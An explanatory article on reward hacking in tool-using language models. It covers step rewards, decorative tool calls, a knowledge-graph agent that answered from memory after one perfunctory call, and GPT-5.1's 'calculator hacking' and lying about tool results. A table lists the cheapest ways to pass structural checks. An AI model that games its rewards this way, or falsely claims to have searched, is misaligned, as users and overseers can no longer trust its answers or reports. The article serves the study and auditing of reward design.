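# Reward hacking in tool-using language models: step rewards earned without using what the tools return

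## Step rewards and what it means to use a tool's output

Reward hacking occurs when a system learns during training to raise its score without doing the work that its designers wanted the score to measure. When developers train language models to call outside programs, they often give small rewards for single steps, such as writing a search query in the right format. These models are prone to collecting the rewards while ignoring the search results and answering from memory, that is, from what their weights already encode.

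Tools are outside programs such as search engines, databases, calculators and image croppers. A tool call is the request that the model writes. The tool output is what the program returns into the model's context, the running text that the model continues. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a question, with its reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer.

### One trajectory and its score

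*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) prints several trajectories from a model trained to use a search engine. One question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The model writes the query "Curious fragrance information" between two markers. At the closing marker, the surrounding software pauses the model, runs the query and pastes the results into the text, and the model then continues. The results name Britney Spears. A second query, "Britney Spears birthplace", returns McComb, Mississippi. The model searches once more, for the location of McComb, and correctly answers "McComb, Mississippi". A version trained without a search engine named Beyoncé as the singer and answered "Houston".

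Both versions learned by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and the training step shifts the weights so that the text of higher-scoring attempts becomes more probable and the text of lower-scoring ones less so. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same question. The shift applies only to text that the model wrote. When Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved passages from it, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 over seven question sets, compared with 0.343 when the passages were included. This procedure does not directly teach the model to use a tool's output, so the model forms that habit only if the score favours it.

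*Search-R1* uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The score is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is also verifiable, meaning that a fixed rule computes it automatically. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces verifiable rewards to two 2024 works, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3, and *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) gives answer correctness and valid format as typical examples. A reward for an intermediate step can also be verifiable, because the term refers only to how the score is computed.

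### Why developers added step rewards

An outcome reward gives every action in a trajectory the same credit. In the fragrance example, the search that found the birthplace gets no more credit than the later search that looked up the town. This matters more as trajectories grow. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts the trajectories of tool-using agents at 10 to more than 100 turns, and points out that a single wrong call at turn 3 can lead to dozens of correct actions after it receiving the same penalty. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failed attempt may begin with searches that made the answer much easier to reach, while a successful one may include redundant searches and pages that contributed nothing. Training on the outcome alone discourages the useful searches and reinforces the useless ones. On a hard question it may give no signal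 at all, because if every attempt in the group fails, none scores above the average.

A step reward, also called a process reward, scores something that happens before the final answer. *StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) added several to a search model. One rewards queries whose words overlap with reference keywords. Another rewards each round of searching for finding relevant material that earlier rounds missed, and deducts points for documents the model had already retrieved. The StepSearch models beat earlier search-trained models by 11.2 percentage points at 3 billion parameters and 4.2 points at 7 billion. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the step rewards, because the earlier models were published checkpoints with different training data, but it helps explain why the approach spread.

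Many step rewards are simpler than these. A structural check automatically tests a step's form: whether it contains a call, whether the call parses, whether it names the right tool, and whether the parts are in the right order. *ToolRL* (2025) gives a format score of 1 when all required fields appear in the correct order and 0 otherwise. Its score for tool names is the number of names that appear in both the model's calls and a reference solution, divided by the number that appear in either. If the model calls only a search engine and the reference solution uses a search engine and a browser, the score is one half. Other terms compare the calls' parameters.

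One extreme case is a baseline in *SpaceTools* (2025), which gives a tool call a reward of 1 if its format, tool name and arguments all match a recorded reference call. Training never runs the tools, so the reward cannot depend on what they return.

The central difficulty with structural checks is that they don't measure whether the model uses what the tool returns. Let *x* be the question, *c* the call, *o* the output and *y* everything the model writes afterwards. A structural check, s(*x*, *c*), depends only on the question and the call, while use of the tool is a relation between *o* and *y*. Replacing *o* with an empty output therefore leaves s(*x*, *c*) unchanged, whether or not *y* changes.

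Some step rewards do more. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) scores individual Sudoku moves by using a constraint solver to test whether each move is sound. The document reward of Wang and colleagues does depend on *o*, since it compares the retrieved documents with the ones that contain the needed facts. But it doesn't check whether the model uses those documents, so a model that retrieves the right ones and then answers from memory still gets the full reward.

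### Consuming a tool output

A model consumes a tool output when its later reasoning, later calls or answer depend on the content returned, so that different content would have led to a different continuation. A decorative call is one whose output the model does not consume. A structural shortcut is behaviour that passes the structural checks without consuming tool outputs.

Whether a model uses a tool's output depends on what it would have written if the tool had returned something else, so a transcript alone cannot settle the question. *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) similarly examines which evidence an agent uses and whether that use affects its final decision. It also shows that testing the tool in isolation can mislead. Masking the region the tool had selected did not lower the score, because the tool then selected another region.

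Models sample their text at random, so two continuations can differ even when the tool output is identical. Applying the definition therefore means comparing the probabilities P(*y* | *x*, *c*, *o*) and P(*y* | *x*, *c*, *o*′), where *o*′ is the substitute content. It also means choosing *o*′, and different choices measure different things, since a model might react to a blank result but miss a subtly false one. Zhang makes the same point about credit for actions, noting that a different reference action defines a different quantity.

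Using what a tool returns does not guarantee a right answer. When asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the *Search-R1* model retrieved a passage that calls the self-titled record "The Blue Album" and repeated this in its reasoning, but answered "Weezer" instead of the reference answer, "The Blue Album".

Four cases show how far the definition reaches.

The model that answered "Houston" made no call, so it had no output to use. It answered openly from memory. This is not a structural shortcut, because the attempt would fail any check that a call was made. Answering without a call isn't always a fault, either. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that current agents tend to call tools indiscriminately, even when they can answer directly. On questions they can answer directly, the attempt without a call is better, and a reward for calling encourages unnecessary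 calls.

Inventing a tool's output is a structural shortcut. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) provoked this behavior by replacing the text of a tool's response with the word "content". A research agent trained on format and answer scores wrote that it had found the information and went on to its next check. The call was valid, but the agent reasoned from material that the tool never returned. This only shows how the agent behaves when the response is empty; it might still have used facts from a real passage. In a cruder variant, the model writes the response block itself and no program runs. A check that only looks for such a block in the transcript would pass it, which is a good reason for the software to halt the model after each query and insert the results, as Jin and colleagues did.

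The same experiment contains an output that a model read and rightly rejected. Ma and colleagues require their own model to begin each reasoning step with a verdict on whether the last output helped, and to cite the passages it relied on. When a tool returned the word "content", the model gave the verdict "no", cited nothing and turned to another tool. No part of the output reached the answer, so a search for shared words would classify the call as decorative. Under the counterfactual definition, the model consumed the output if a useful passage would have changed the verdict and the next move. This condition is needed because a model could also learn to write "no" every time.

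An output that confirms what the model was already going to answer is harder to classify. The third search in the fragrance trajectory is an example. The model already had "McComb, Mississippi" from the second search, and after the third it wrote that it knew the state "from the previous search". Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as self-verification. Wang and colleagues saw repetitive confirming queries in their own training, but they argue that such queries waste the search budget and amplify hallucinations. If the third passage had been different but accurate, the answer would presumably have stayed the same. If the passage had placed McComb in Ohio, a model that was really checking might have searched again, but it might also have kept its answer, reasonably, because the passage about Spears was better evidence. An unchanged answer could therefore mean that the model ignored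 the output or that it weighed the output and overruled it. The definition doesn't make clear how to classify such cases, and an auditor can report only which changes to the content made a difference.

### Reward hacking and tool-call hacking

The formal account of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy that training maximises. A policy is a way of behaving, here a model with particular weights, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains π and π′ such that

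J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, it ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the second result twice as highly. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen happens to be unhackable, but such cases are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. They acknowledge that this condition is severe, because a single such pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, whether or not training would find it.

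The same reversal can occur with tools. Suppose, hypothetically, that the reward is the average of four scores: three for structural checks and one for the correctness of the answer. Model A passes each check in 90% of its attempts, uses what the tools return and answers 60% of questions correctly, so its average reward is 0.825. Model B writes flawless calls and passes every check, but it ignores the outputs and answers 40% of questions correctly from memory, so its average reward is 0.85. The proxy reward is higher for B even though A answers more questions correctly.

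Whether B's decorative calls count as reward hacking depends on what the true reward is and how reward hacking is defined. If B's memory were as accurate as A's searches, the two models would be equally accurate, and by that standard B's calls would only waste time and money. People who still object to B want more than accuracy on the training questions. They want answers that follow the tool when it disagrees with the model's memory, for example because a fact has changed since the model was trained. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term "reward hacking" only when a policy does worse than a base policy on the true reward. If the base policy is the starting model and the true reward is accuracy, a model whose calls became decorative while its accuracy rose would not be reward hacking.

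Ma and colleagues gave the tool-specific failure its name, tool-call hacking, in October 2025. They had in mind agents trained on a weighted sum of two scores,

R = λ R_format + (1 − λ) R_answer,

where R_format tests the syntax of the trajectory, R_answer tests the final answer, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Tool-call hacking occurs when a policy earns high reward by satisfying both, while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on the content that the tools return. They describe two symptoms: the agent falls back on one tool or one fixed pattern of calls, and meaningful changes to the returned content leave its reasoning and answers as they were. Only the second restates the definition. An agent might use a single search engine for everything and still read each result with care.

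They apply the term only to retrieval tools, reasoning that the output of a calculator or code interpreter usually goes straight into the answer, where an error is easy to notice.

The format score of Ma and colleagues already checks the structure of the trajectory, so their definition of tool-call hacking needs little change to cover step rewards, which add more checks of the same kind. The causal clause stays as it is, but the clause about the answer has to be looser. In their definition the hacking policy also satisfies the answer score, whereas a model with step rewards can collect a good part of its reward on questions it gets wrong. Structural shortcuts therefore include both tool-call hacking and cases in which the answers are poor. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) reports one such case, in which a model trained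 to query a knowledge graph made a single perfunctory call per question and answered from memory, wrongly more often than not.

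## Two documented cases: a knowledge-graph agent and GPT-5.1

Sun and Kazakov published the reward behind their model's perfunctory tool calls and a classification of all its test attempts, so readers can trace what the model did and what it earned. The second case is GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released to users in November 2025. It sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI has measured how often its models do this but has not published the exact reward.

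### The knowledge-graph task

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of two entities and the relation between them, such as "Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu". Sun and Kazakov used part of Freebase, a large public graph. The part they used has 2.59 million entities, 7,058 relations and 8.3 million triples. Their questions, 27,639 for training and 3,531 for testing, came from Complex WebQuestions, a dataset from Tel Aviv University's TAU NLP group whose questions require reasoning over several web snippets.

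The model could query the graph with four commands, or verbs:

- get_tail_relations(e) lists the relations that lead out of entity e.
- get_head_relations(e) lists the relations that lead into e.
- get_tail_entities(e, r) lists the entities that relation r leads to from e.
- get_head_entities(e, r) follows r in the opposite direction.

The model had up to five turns per question to call the tools. A failed lookup returned an empty list with no explanation, so the model could not tell whether it had the wrong entity, the wrong relation or both. Sun and Kazakov chose this bare interface to test whether a training recipe that works for Python and web search still works when errors carry almost no information.

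The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Before reinforcement learning, it learned the format of tool calls from 5,000 example trajectories, which a program had built from the known path to each answer. After this stage, it made 4.96 calls per question, almost the maximum, but answered only about 0.1% of the test questions correctly.

### The collapse under an outcome reward

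The first reward depended only on the final answer:

r_out = ½ EM + ½ F1.

EM, the exact-match score, is 1 if the answer matches the reference after a program removes differences in capitals, articles, punctuation and spacing, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words and equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Oak Park" and the model answers "Oak Park Illinois", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8. EM is 0, so r_out is 0.4.

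After training on this reward, the model scored 0% exact match, and none of its 3,531 responses had a valid format. A second run, with the published settings of *Search-R1*, ended the same way, and the model made no tool calls. Yet 36.5% of the responses in the second run contained the reference answer. The model could still produce many of the answers, but it had stopped presenting them in the required format.

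Sun and Kazakov blame the sparseness of the reward. Exact matches are rare early on, so the model gets little guidance before its output settles into a repetitive pattern. Outcome rewards don't always fail this way, since Jin and colleagues trained *Search-R1* successfully with one. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2026) offers another explanation for collapses of this kind. On a question-answering task modelled on *Search-R1*, training stagnated, then decayed steadily and finally collapsed, as the model assigned lower and lower probability to its own responses. Adding a penalty that applies only when an action's likelihood falls improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's results by a relative 37.1%. If the same thing happened on the knowledge graph, changing the training algorithm might have made the outcome reward work, but Sun and Kazakov changed the reward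 instead.

### The four-part step reward

The new reward kept r_out and added three terms. T is the list of calls in an attempt, and |T| is the number of calls. The reference chain is the sequence of triples that leads from the question to the answer.

r_valid = (number of calls in T that parse as one of the four commands) / |T|

r_path = 1 if at least one call in T queries a relation on the reference chain, and 0 otherwise

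r_coh = the degree of match between each passage of reasoning and the call that follows it

All four terms have equal weight. Sun and Kazakov describe r_coh as a sequence match but do not give the matching rule. Presumably r_coh rewards a model that writes "I will look up the relations of this book" and then looks them up.

All three new terms are structural checks. r_path comes closest to rewarding substance, because the model has to pick a relevant relation out of thousands, but it scores only the request, not the reply. Sun and Kazakov present the reward as a knowledge-graph counterpart to *StepSearch*, though the resemblance is partial because *StepSearch* also scored the returned documents.

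With this reward the model reached 32.5% exact match, up from 0%, but part of the gain is just the recovered format. On the looser test of whether the response contains the reference answer, the model scored 45.3%, compared with 36.5% for the outcome-only model that never called a tool. The training curves would not have shown a problem, because reward and accuracy stayed correlated at 0.95 to 0.97 throughout.

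The model made one call per question on average, and every call was get_tail_relations, the only one of the four commands that never returns an empty list. No reward term gives credit for a non-empty response, so the formulas alone do not explain why the model learned to use only this command.

### A single call, step by step

This invented example uses Freebase-style relation names. The question is which town the author of *The Old Man and the Sea* was born in. The model writes that it should look at the book's relations and calls get_tail_relations on the book. The graph returns a list of relation names, including book.written_work.author. The model then answers "Oak Park" without making another call. If it were using the graph, it would first have followed that relation to Ernest Hemingway, then people.person.place_of_birth to Oak Park.

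Neither Hemingway nor any town appears in the list. The call presumably didn't affect the answer, which would have been the same if the graph had returned the relations of a different book.

The call is still a sensible way to begin. *GraphWalker* (2026), a more elaborate system for answering questions from a knowledge graph, requires its model to list an entity's relations before asking for any facts about it. According to Sun and Kazakov, GraphWalker reaches 79.6% exact match on the same benchmark, with far more training examples and additional components for ranking results. Because a real lookup and an abandoned one can begin with the same call, a check on the first call alone could not distinguish them.

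If the total is the average of the four terms, the invented attempt probably scores 0.75. Three terms are 1 because the answer is right, the call parses, and the reasoning matches the call. The fourth, r_path, is probably 0 because get_tail_relations takes an entity and no relation. If the model had given the wrong answer, "Chicago", it would still have scored 0.5. The full lookup would have scored 1, so the shortcut did not earn the maximum reward.

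Sun and Kazakov show the same contrast on a real test question. The model with the four-part reward made one call, for relations, and then answered from memory. A later model from the same study, which had learned from successful attempts, made two calls and answered from what they returned.

### The correct-via-tool rate

To measure whether answers came from the graph, Sun and Kazakov defined the correct-via-tool rate. It is the share of all questions for which the answer is an exact match and at least one entity that the graph returned appears word for word in it. For the model with the four-part reward, this was 1 question in 3,531, or 0.03%. They sorted every attempt into one of seven categories:

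| Category | Rule | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct via tool | Right answer that contains a returned entity | 1 |
| Correct from memory | Right answer after at least one call, with no returned entity in it | 1,136 |
| Correct without a call | Right answer, no call | about 0 |
| Wrong without a call | Wrong answer, no call | 14 |
| Tool misuse | Wrong answer, and at least one call does not parse | 833 |
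| Graph incomplete | Wrong answer, and every response is empty or unrelated to the reference facts | 209 |
| Wrong answer | All other wrong answers | 1,338 |

The figure of 1 in 3,531 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure counts entities and the model used a command that returns relations. A model that carefully studied every list of relations and then stopped would also have scored close to zero. The choice of command is stronger evidence. A list of relation names can hardly contain the name of a town or a person, so a model that stops there must get the answer from somewhere else. Sun and Kazakov also found that the model they tested did no better with the tools than without them.

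On other models, the measure can overcount or undercount use of the tool. If the model in the invented example had made all three calls, ignored the results and written "Oak Park" from memory, its answer would still have counted as correct via the tool, because the graph would also have returned "Oak Park". Long lists of returned entities make such coincidences more likely. The measure also misses answers that paraphrase an entity or rest on counting or comparing several, and it leaves out every attempt in which the model used the graph but got the answer wrong.

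One comparison in the study suggests that the undercount can be large. The most accurate 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and Kazakov trained had a correct-via-tool rate of 5.8%. When they took away its tools, its accuracy on a smaller set of 200 questions fell by 12 percentage points. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the samples and settings differ, but the tools seem to have contributed to more right answers than the word-for-word test detected.

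"Correct from memory" is a residual category that reveals little about where the knowledge came from. Sun and Kazakov separated the 975 questions that the original Qwen model could answer at least once in ten attempts from the other 2,556. Their trained model got 69.6% of the first group right, as expected of a model that relies on memory, but it also got 18.3% of the second group right, or about 470 questions. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model some new facts from the training questions, or to phrase familiar answers in a way that exact match accepts. The study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

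### Loose ends and scope

In a note on the low "graph incomplete" count, Sun and Kazakov write that this model "almost never calls a tool". That conflicts with their published figures. Only 14 attempts contain no call and the average is 1.00 calls per attempt, so nearly every attempt must contain exactly one. A simpler explanation for the low count is that get_tail_relations never returns an empty list.

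The 833 cases of tool misuse are harder to explain. Each contains a call that does not parse, and the model made only one call per attempt, so nearly a quarter of all attempts had no working call. The true number could be higher, because the classifier looks for malformed calls only when the answer is wrong. These malformed calls seem to contradict the statement that every call was get_tail_relations, unless the count includes calls that named the command but got its arguments wrong. They also mean that, besides ignoring the tool, the model failed some of its structural checks on the test questions and so did not collect the full reward for syntax.

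The classifier's rule means that the graph returned something related to the reference facts in all 1,338 attempts in the "wrong answer" row. Since the model asked only for relations, the results probably included the one it needed next. So in more than a third of the test questions, the model seems to have had that relation and given a wrong answer instead of following it.

Reporting a failed lookup is the correct response, but it also scores poorly on this benchmark. Sun and Kazakov gave the same four commands to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without training it for the task. Its responses were almost always well formed, but on about 78% of a sample of 200 questions it reported that it could not retrieve what it needed. Its responses contained the reference answer for 6.2% of 500 questions, compared with 45.3% for the trained model that ignored the graph. The two models were prepared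 differently, so the comparison does not test their ability, but it does show how strongly a benchmark of this kind can favour answering from memory over admitting that the lookup failed.

The study covers one main model, one set of questions, one training algorithm and one tool interface, and the result for the four-part reward comes from a single training run. The confidence interval around the correct-via-tool rate, 0.00 to 0.16%, reflects the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs. Sun and Kazakov also picked the versions to report while monitoring results on the full test set. This seems to have done little harm. When they picked again using only 800 of the questions, the model scored 32.6% on the remaining 2,731. They then tried further reward designs, each of which fixed one problem but ran into another.

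### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call the behaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1 calculator hacking. The model "uses the browser tool as a calculator" while behaving as though it had performed a search. They examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series, and calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it a form of reward hacking and reports that it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour tracked in these releases.

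The only evidence that the behaviour was reward hacking is OpenAI's own statement. Williams and colleagues do not explain what caused it, and nobody outside the company can check which score it raised without seeing the reward. A bonus for any use of the browser could explain it, as could a grader that prefers answers that look researched. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, lists what appears to be the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", among behaviours it classes as deceptive. That name suggests another possible advantage, which is that the model does not have to cite pages for a calculation as it would for an answer based on a search.

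### Simulating a deployment

Williams and colleagues wanted to find such behaviours before release and estimate how common they would be. Their method, deployment simulation, starts from real conversations with an earlier model. The software cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. After release, the same grading model runs on real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare their forecasts with the actual rates.

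Williams and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.1 retrospectively and found that the audit would have surfaced calculator hacking before release. Hand-written tests might easily have missed it, because someone would first have had to think of testing for it. The researchers describe this result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, since it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour.

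Forecasting the rate went much worse. In real use, calculator hacking appeared in 11.0 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 responses. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled to 35.2. The forecast was about 21 times too low, the largest error among the 20 behaviours the team tracked for that model. It came from an improved version of the simulation, which the team finalised after the release but before looking at the outcomes. In its safety report, OpenAI had taken an earlier round of estimates as a sign that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely.

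The error could have arisen because GPT-5.4's users had different conversations from GPT-5.2's, or because the simulated environment differed from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so that any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the environment. They attribute most of the calculator-hacking error to the environment. With a perfect environment, their largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that the main fault, which they have since corrected, was software that generated responses differently from the live product. Tools also make such simulations harder, because a browser's output depends on the state of the web at the time.

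The underestimate also makes the detection result less encouraging. At 1.7 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 responses would contain three or four cases. For their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed that they would reliably notice a new behaviour once it occurred ten times. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, a simulation of 200,000 responses might well have missed it.

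The realised rate, about one in 2,800, is a share of all responses in the sample, many of which presumably involved no browser call. The rate among responses that did use the browser must be higher, and an auditor of tool use would want that number. The counts also depend on a grading model, which read each response together with the reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote before it.

### Whether the model used the result

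Calculator hacking is hard to classify under the definitions that fit the knowledge-graph model. Suppose a user asks for 18% of 2,450. The model sends the multiplication to its browser tool, receives 441, and presents the figure as something it looked up. If the tool had returned 442, the model might well have answered 442. If so, it consumed the output, the call was not decorative, the attempt was not a structural shortcut, and only the claim to have searched was false.

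Now suppose the user asks about a recent change in tax law. The model sends the browser an unrelated sum, then answers from memory while writing as though it had consulted sources. This would be a structural shortcut in the full sense. OpenAI's short definition covers both versions, and the published figures do not show how often each occurred.

The difference matters for detecting the behaviour. In the tax example, changing the tool's output would expose the problem, because the answer would stay the same. In the percentage example, that test would miss the behaviour, and so would searching the answer for returned text, since 441 appears in both the tool's output and the answer. Ma and colleagues left calculators out of their definition of tool-call hacking, but here the model uses a retrieval tool as a calculator, so a rule that sorts tools by name would misclassify it.

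Williams and colleagues separately track what they call lying about tools, in which a model misstates a tool's output or invents a result. This was far more common than calculator hacking. The rate was 206.8 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, up from 65.0 for GPT-5.2, and this time the forecast of 198.2 was close. In the percentage example, by contrast, the model correctly reports a real output. To catch the false claim, a grader has to compare the search the model implies it made with the text it sent to the browser.

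## Checking a step reward before training

Sun and Kazakov found the weakness in their four-part reward only after training a model on it. Anyone who has a reward's formula can find many such weaknesses before training by calculating by hand how much a model could earn while ignoring what its tools return.

### The procedure

1. List every term in the reward with its weight. Work from the code, because written descriptions often leave out caps, special cases and the score for an attempt with no tool call.
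2. Mark what each term reads: the call, the output, or the link between the output and what the model writes afterwards. A term reads something if changing that thing can change the term's score.
3. For each term, write down the cheapest behaviour that earns full marks.
4. Pick one behaviour that satisfies as many terms as possible without using any output, and add up what it earns. Compare the total with what a model would earn by using the tools, first clumsily and then well.

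The second step has a mechanical test. A term does not read the output if its score never changes when an empty output replaces the real one. To test for the link, take one question and one call, two possible outputs *o* and *o*′, and the continuations *y* and *y*′ that the model wrote after each. A term s that scores the output and the continuation separately always satisfies

s(*o*, *y*) + s(*o*′, *y*′) = s(*o*, *y*′) + s(*o*′, *y*).

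If the two sides differ, the term depends on the combination. A term must do this to reward use of the output, but this alone is not enough, because a rule that rewards a right answer only after a non-empty output would also make the two sides differ.

The fourth step matters because the easiest ways to satisfy different reward terms can conflict. For example, a model can't maximise the number of tools it uses and also minimise its calls.

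### Common checks and how to pass them

| Check | What it reads | Cheapest way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The call | Write the same well-formed call for every question |
| Tool name | The call | Name the tool that appears most often in the reference solutions |
| Match to a reference step | The call | Guess the usual first step for this type of question, or try many calls if extra ones cost nothing |
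| Order | The call | Recite a fixed sequence of calls |
| Non-empty output | The output | Use a command that always returns something, or a very broad query |
| Number of tools used | The call | Call each tool once and ignore the results |
| Citation of an existing source ID | The answer and the list of sources | Cite any real source, whether or not the model retrieved it |

None of these behaviours requires the model to read anything a tool returned. The row on reference steps is a partial exception, because a check that also compares arguments can force the model to read an earlier output. The chemistry reward described below works this way.

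Software can do part of this work. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated 500 wrong tool calls per run and counted how many a checker accepted as its rules grew stricter. A checker that tested only for the required fields accepted 437 of them. Adding a test of the tool's name reduced the count to 374, and also comparing the argument values reduced it to 187. The count reached zero only after the checker also rejected extra fields, duplicate fields and any text around the call. The tasks were toy examples, and because the set contained no correct calls, the experiment doesn't show how many of those the strictest checker would reject.

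Another approach is to edit a model's existing attempts and compare the rewards for the original and edited versions. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this with search agents in *HERALD*. One edit deleted every search but kept the answer and its citations. A reward based only on the answer gave both versions the same score. When they added a small penalty for each tool call, the edited version scored higher because it avoided the penalty. A fuller reward, with penalties for citing material the agent had not retrieved, always gave this edit a lower score than the original. When the edit instead replaced a citation with a real passage the agent had never retrieved, the edited version scored at least as well as the original under this reward in 4.3% to 6.7% of cases, depending on how they chose the passage.

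The same audit shows why the total matters more than any single term. In one logged case, the false citation gained 0.81 under the original reward. A stronger penalty of 1.2 for citing unretrieved passages turned the gain into a loss of 0.39. A larger set of penalties looked stricter but was easier to cheat. It turned the loss back into a gain of 0.41 because the edit also removed a penalty of 0.8 that the original citation had incurred.

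### A worked example

This example uses the same four equally weighted reward terms as the knowledge-graph study: answer, syntax, path and coherence. The scores below are assumed averages, not measurements.

| Behaviour | Answer | Syntax | Path | Coherence | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: one decorative call, then an answer from memory | 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Unskilled genuine use | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
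| Skilled genuine use | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

A beginner at using the graph writes some malformed calls, often picks the wrong relation, and gets lost before reaching the answer. The shortcut scores slightly higher than the beginner, and a skilled user of the graph scores much higher than both.

In general, let w_a be the weight of the answer term and w_i the weight of structural term i. Let A_S and A_T be the average answer scores of the shortcut and of genuine tool use, and let s_i and t_i be their average scores on term i. The shortcut earns more when

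w_a (A_S − A_T) + Σ w_i (s_i − t_i) > 0.

The first part measures how much better memory is than the tools at getting the answer right, and the second measures how much better the shortcut scores on form. In the example, the second part is zero when the shortcut is compared with the beginner, because the shortcut gains 0.2 on syntax and 0.2 on coherence but loses 0.4 on path. Its whole lead, 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, comes from the answer term. Changing the weight of the answer while keeping the other three weights equal would therefore not put the beginner ahead.

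The structural terms do explain why the model makes a call at all. An answer from memory with no call would earn only 0.09 if the other three terms are then zero. That condition needs checking in the code, because the syntax term divides by the number of calls and is undefined when there are none.

Doubling the weight of the path term would reverse the order, with the shortcut at 0.47 and the beginner at 0.51, but it would also increase the reward for a better shortcut. A model that learned to guess one relevant relation for its query and then answered from memory would score 0.35, 1, 1 and 1. Under the original equal weights, it would average 0.84, which is 0.04 below the skilled user.

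The shortcut can also be a local optimum, meaning that every small change to the model's behaviour lowers the reward or leaves it unchanged, even though a better policy exists. Suppose the model uses the graph properly on a fraction q of questions and takes the shortcut on the rest. Let k be its skill with the graph, from 0 for the beginner to 1 for the expert, and suppose the reward for genuine use rises in a straight line between them. The average reward is then

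J(q, k) = 0.5875 + q (0.3375k − 0.05).

At q = 0 the model always takes the shortcut and earns 0.5875. The bracket is negative while k is below about 0.15, so at low skill, using the graph slightly more often reduces the reward. Improving k alone changes nothing at q = 0, because k is multiplied by q. The maximum reward is 0.875, at q = 1 and k = 1. Genuine use would start to score higher than the shortcut only about 15% of the way from beginner to expert, but a low-skill model at q = 0 gets no extra reward from a small increase in q or k.

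### A reward for making the right calls

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions with database lookups and calculators. Each question came with a reference chain of two to six tool calls, 3.15 on average. One of the rewards was recall, the share of reference calls that the model also made, with matching names and arguments.

The audit shows that recall depends only on the calls, and that an extra call can raise it but never lower it. The easiest way to get full marks is therefore to keep calling, and nothing in the reward encourages the model to stop and answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which started training without any worked examples, learned to do this. It made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats, and in 97% of attempts it used up its budget without answering.

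Replacing recall with F1, computed here over calls instead of words, cured this. For *m* matched calls, *n* calls by the model and *g* calls in the reference chain,

recall = m / g and F1 = 2m / (n + g).

If the chain has 3 calls and the model makes 18, including those 3, recall is 1 but F1 is 0.29. With three versions of the F1 reward, the model made 3.06 to 3.16 calls per question, and every attempt ended with an answer.

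The final version, which compares arguments as well as names, still does not depend on the answer, but it does test some use of tool outputs. In one example, the model looks up a compound's identifier in the PubChem database, receives 612298, and passes that number to a second tool that returns the molecular weight. The number does not appear in the question, so the model could hardly have written the second call without using the first output. A model might remember the identifiers of well-known compounds, but for obscure ones an argument match is good evidence that it used the earlier output.

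The last output in a chain has no such protection, because no later call depends on it. A model could make both calls correctly, receive a weight of 217.06 and report a different number without losing any reward. The reward may have made answers worse on one model. When Dariani and colleagues applied it to a Llama model that had already learned from worked examples, the model's tool-choice score rose from 94.75 to 95.93, but its share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. On the Qwen model, the share of correct answers rose by 3 points after the same two stages.

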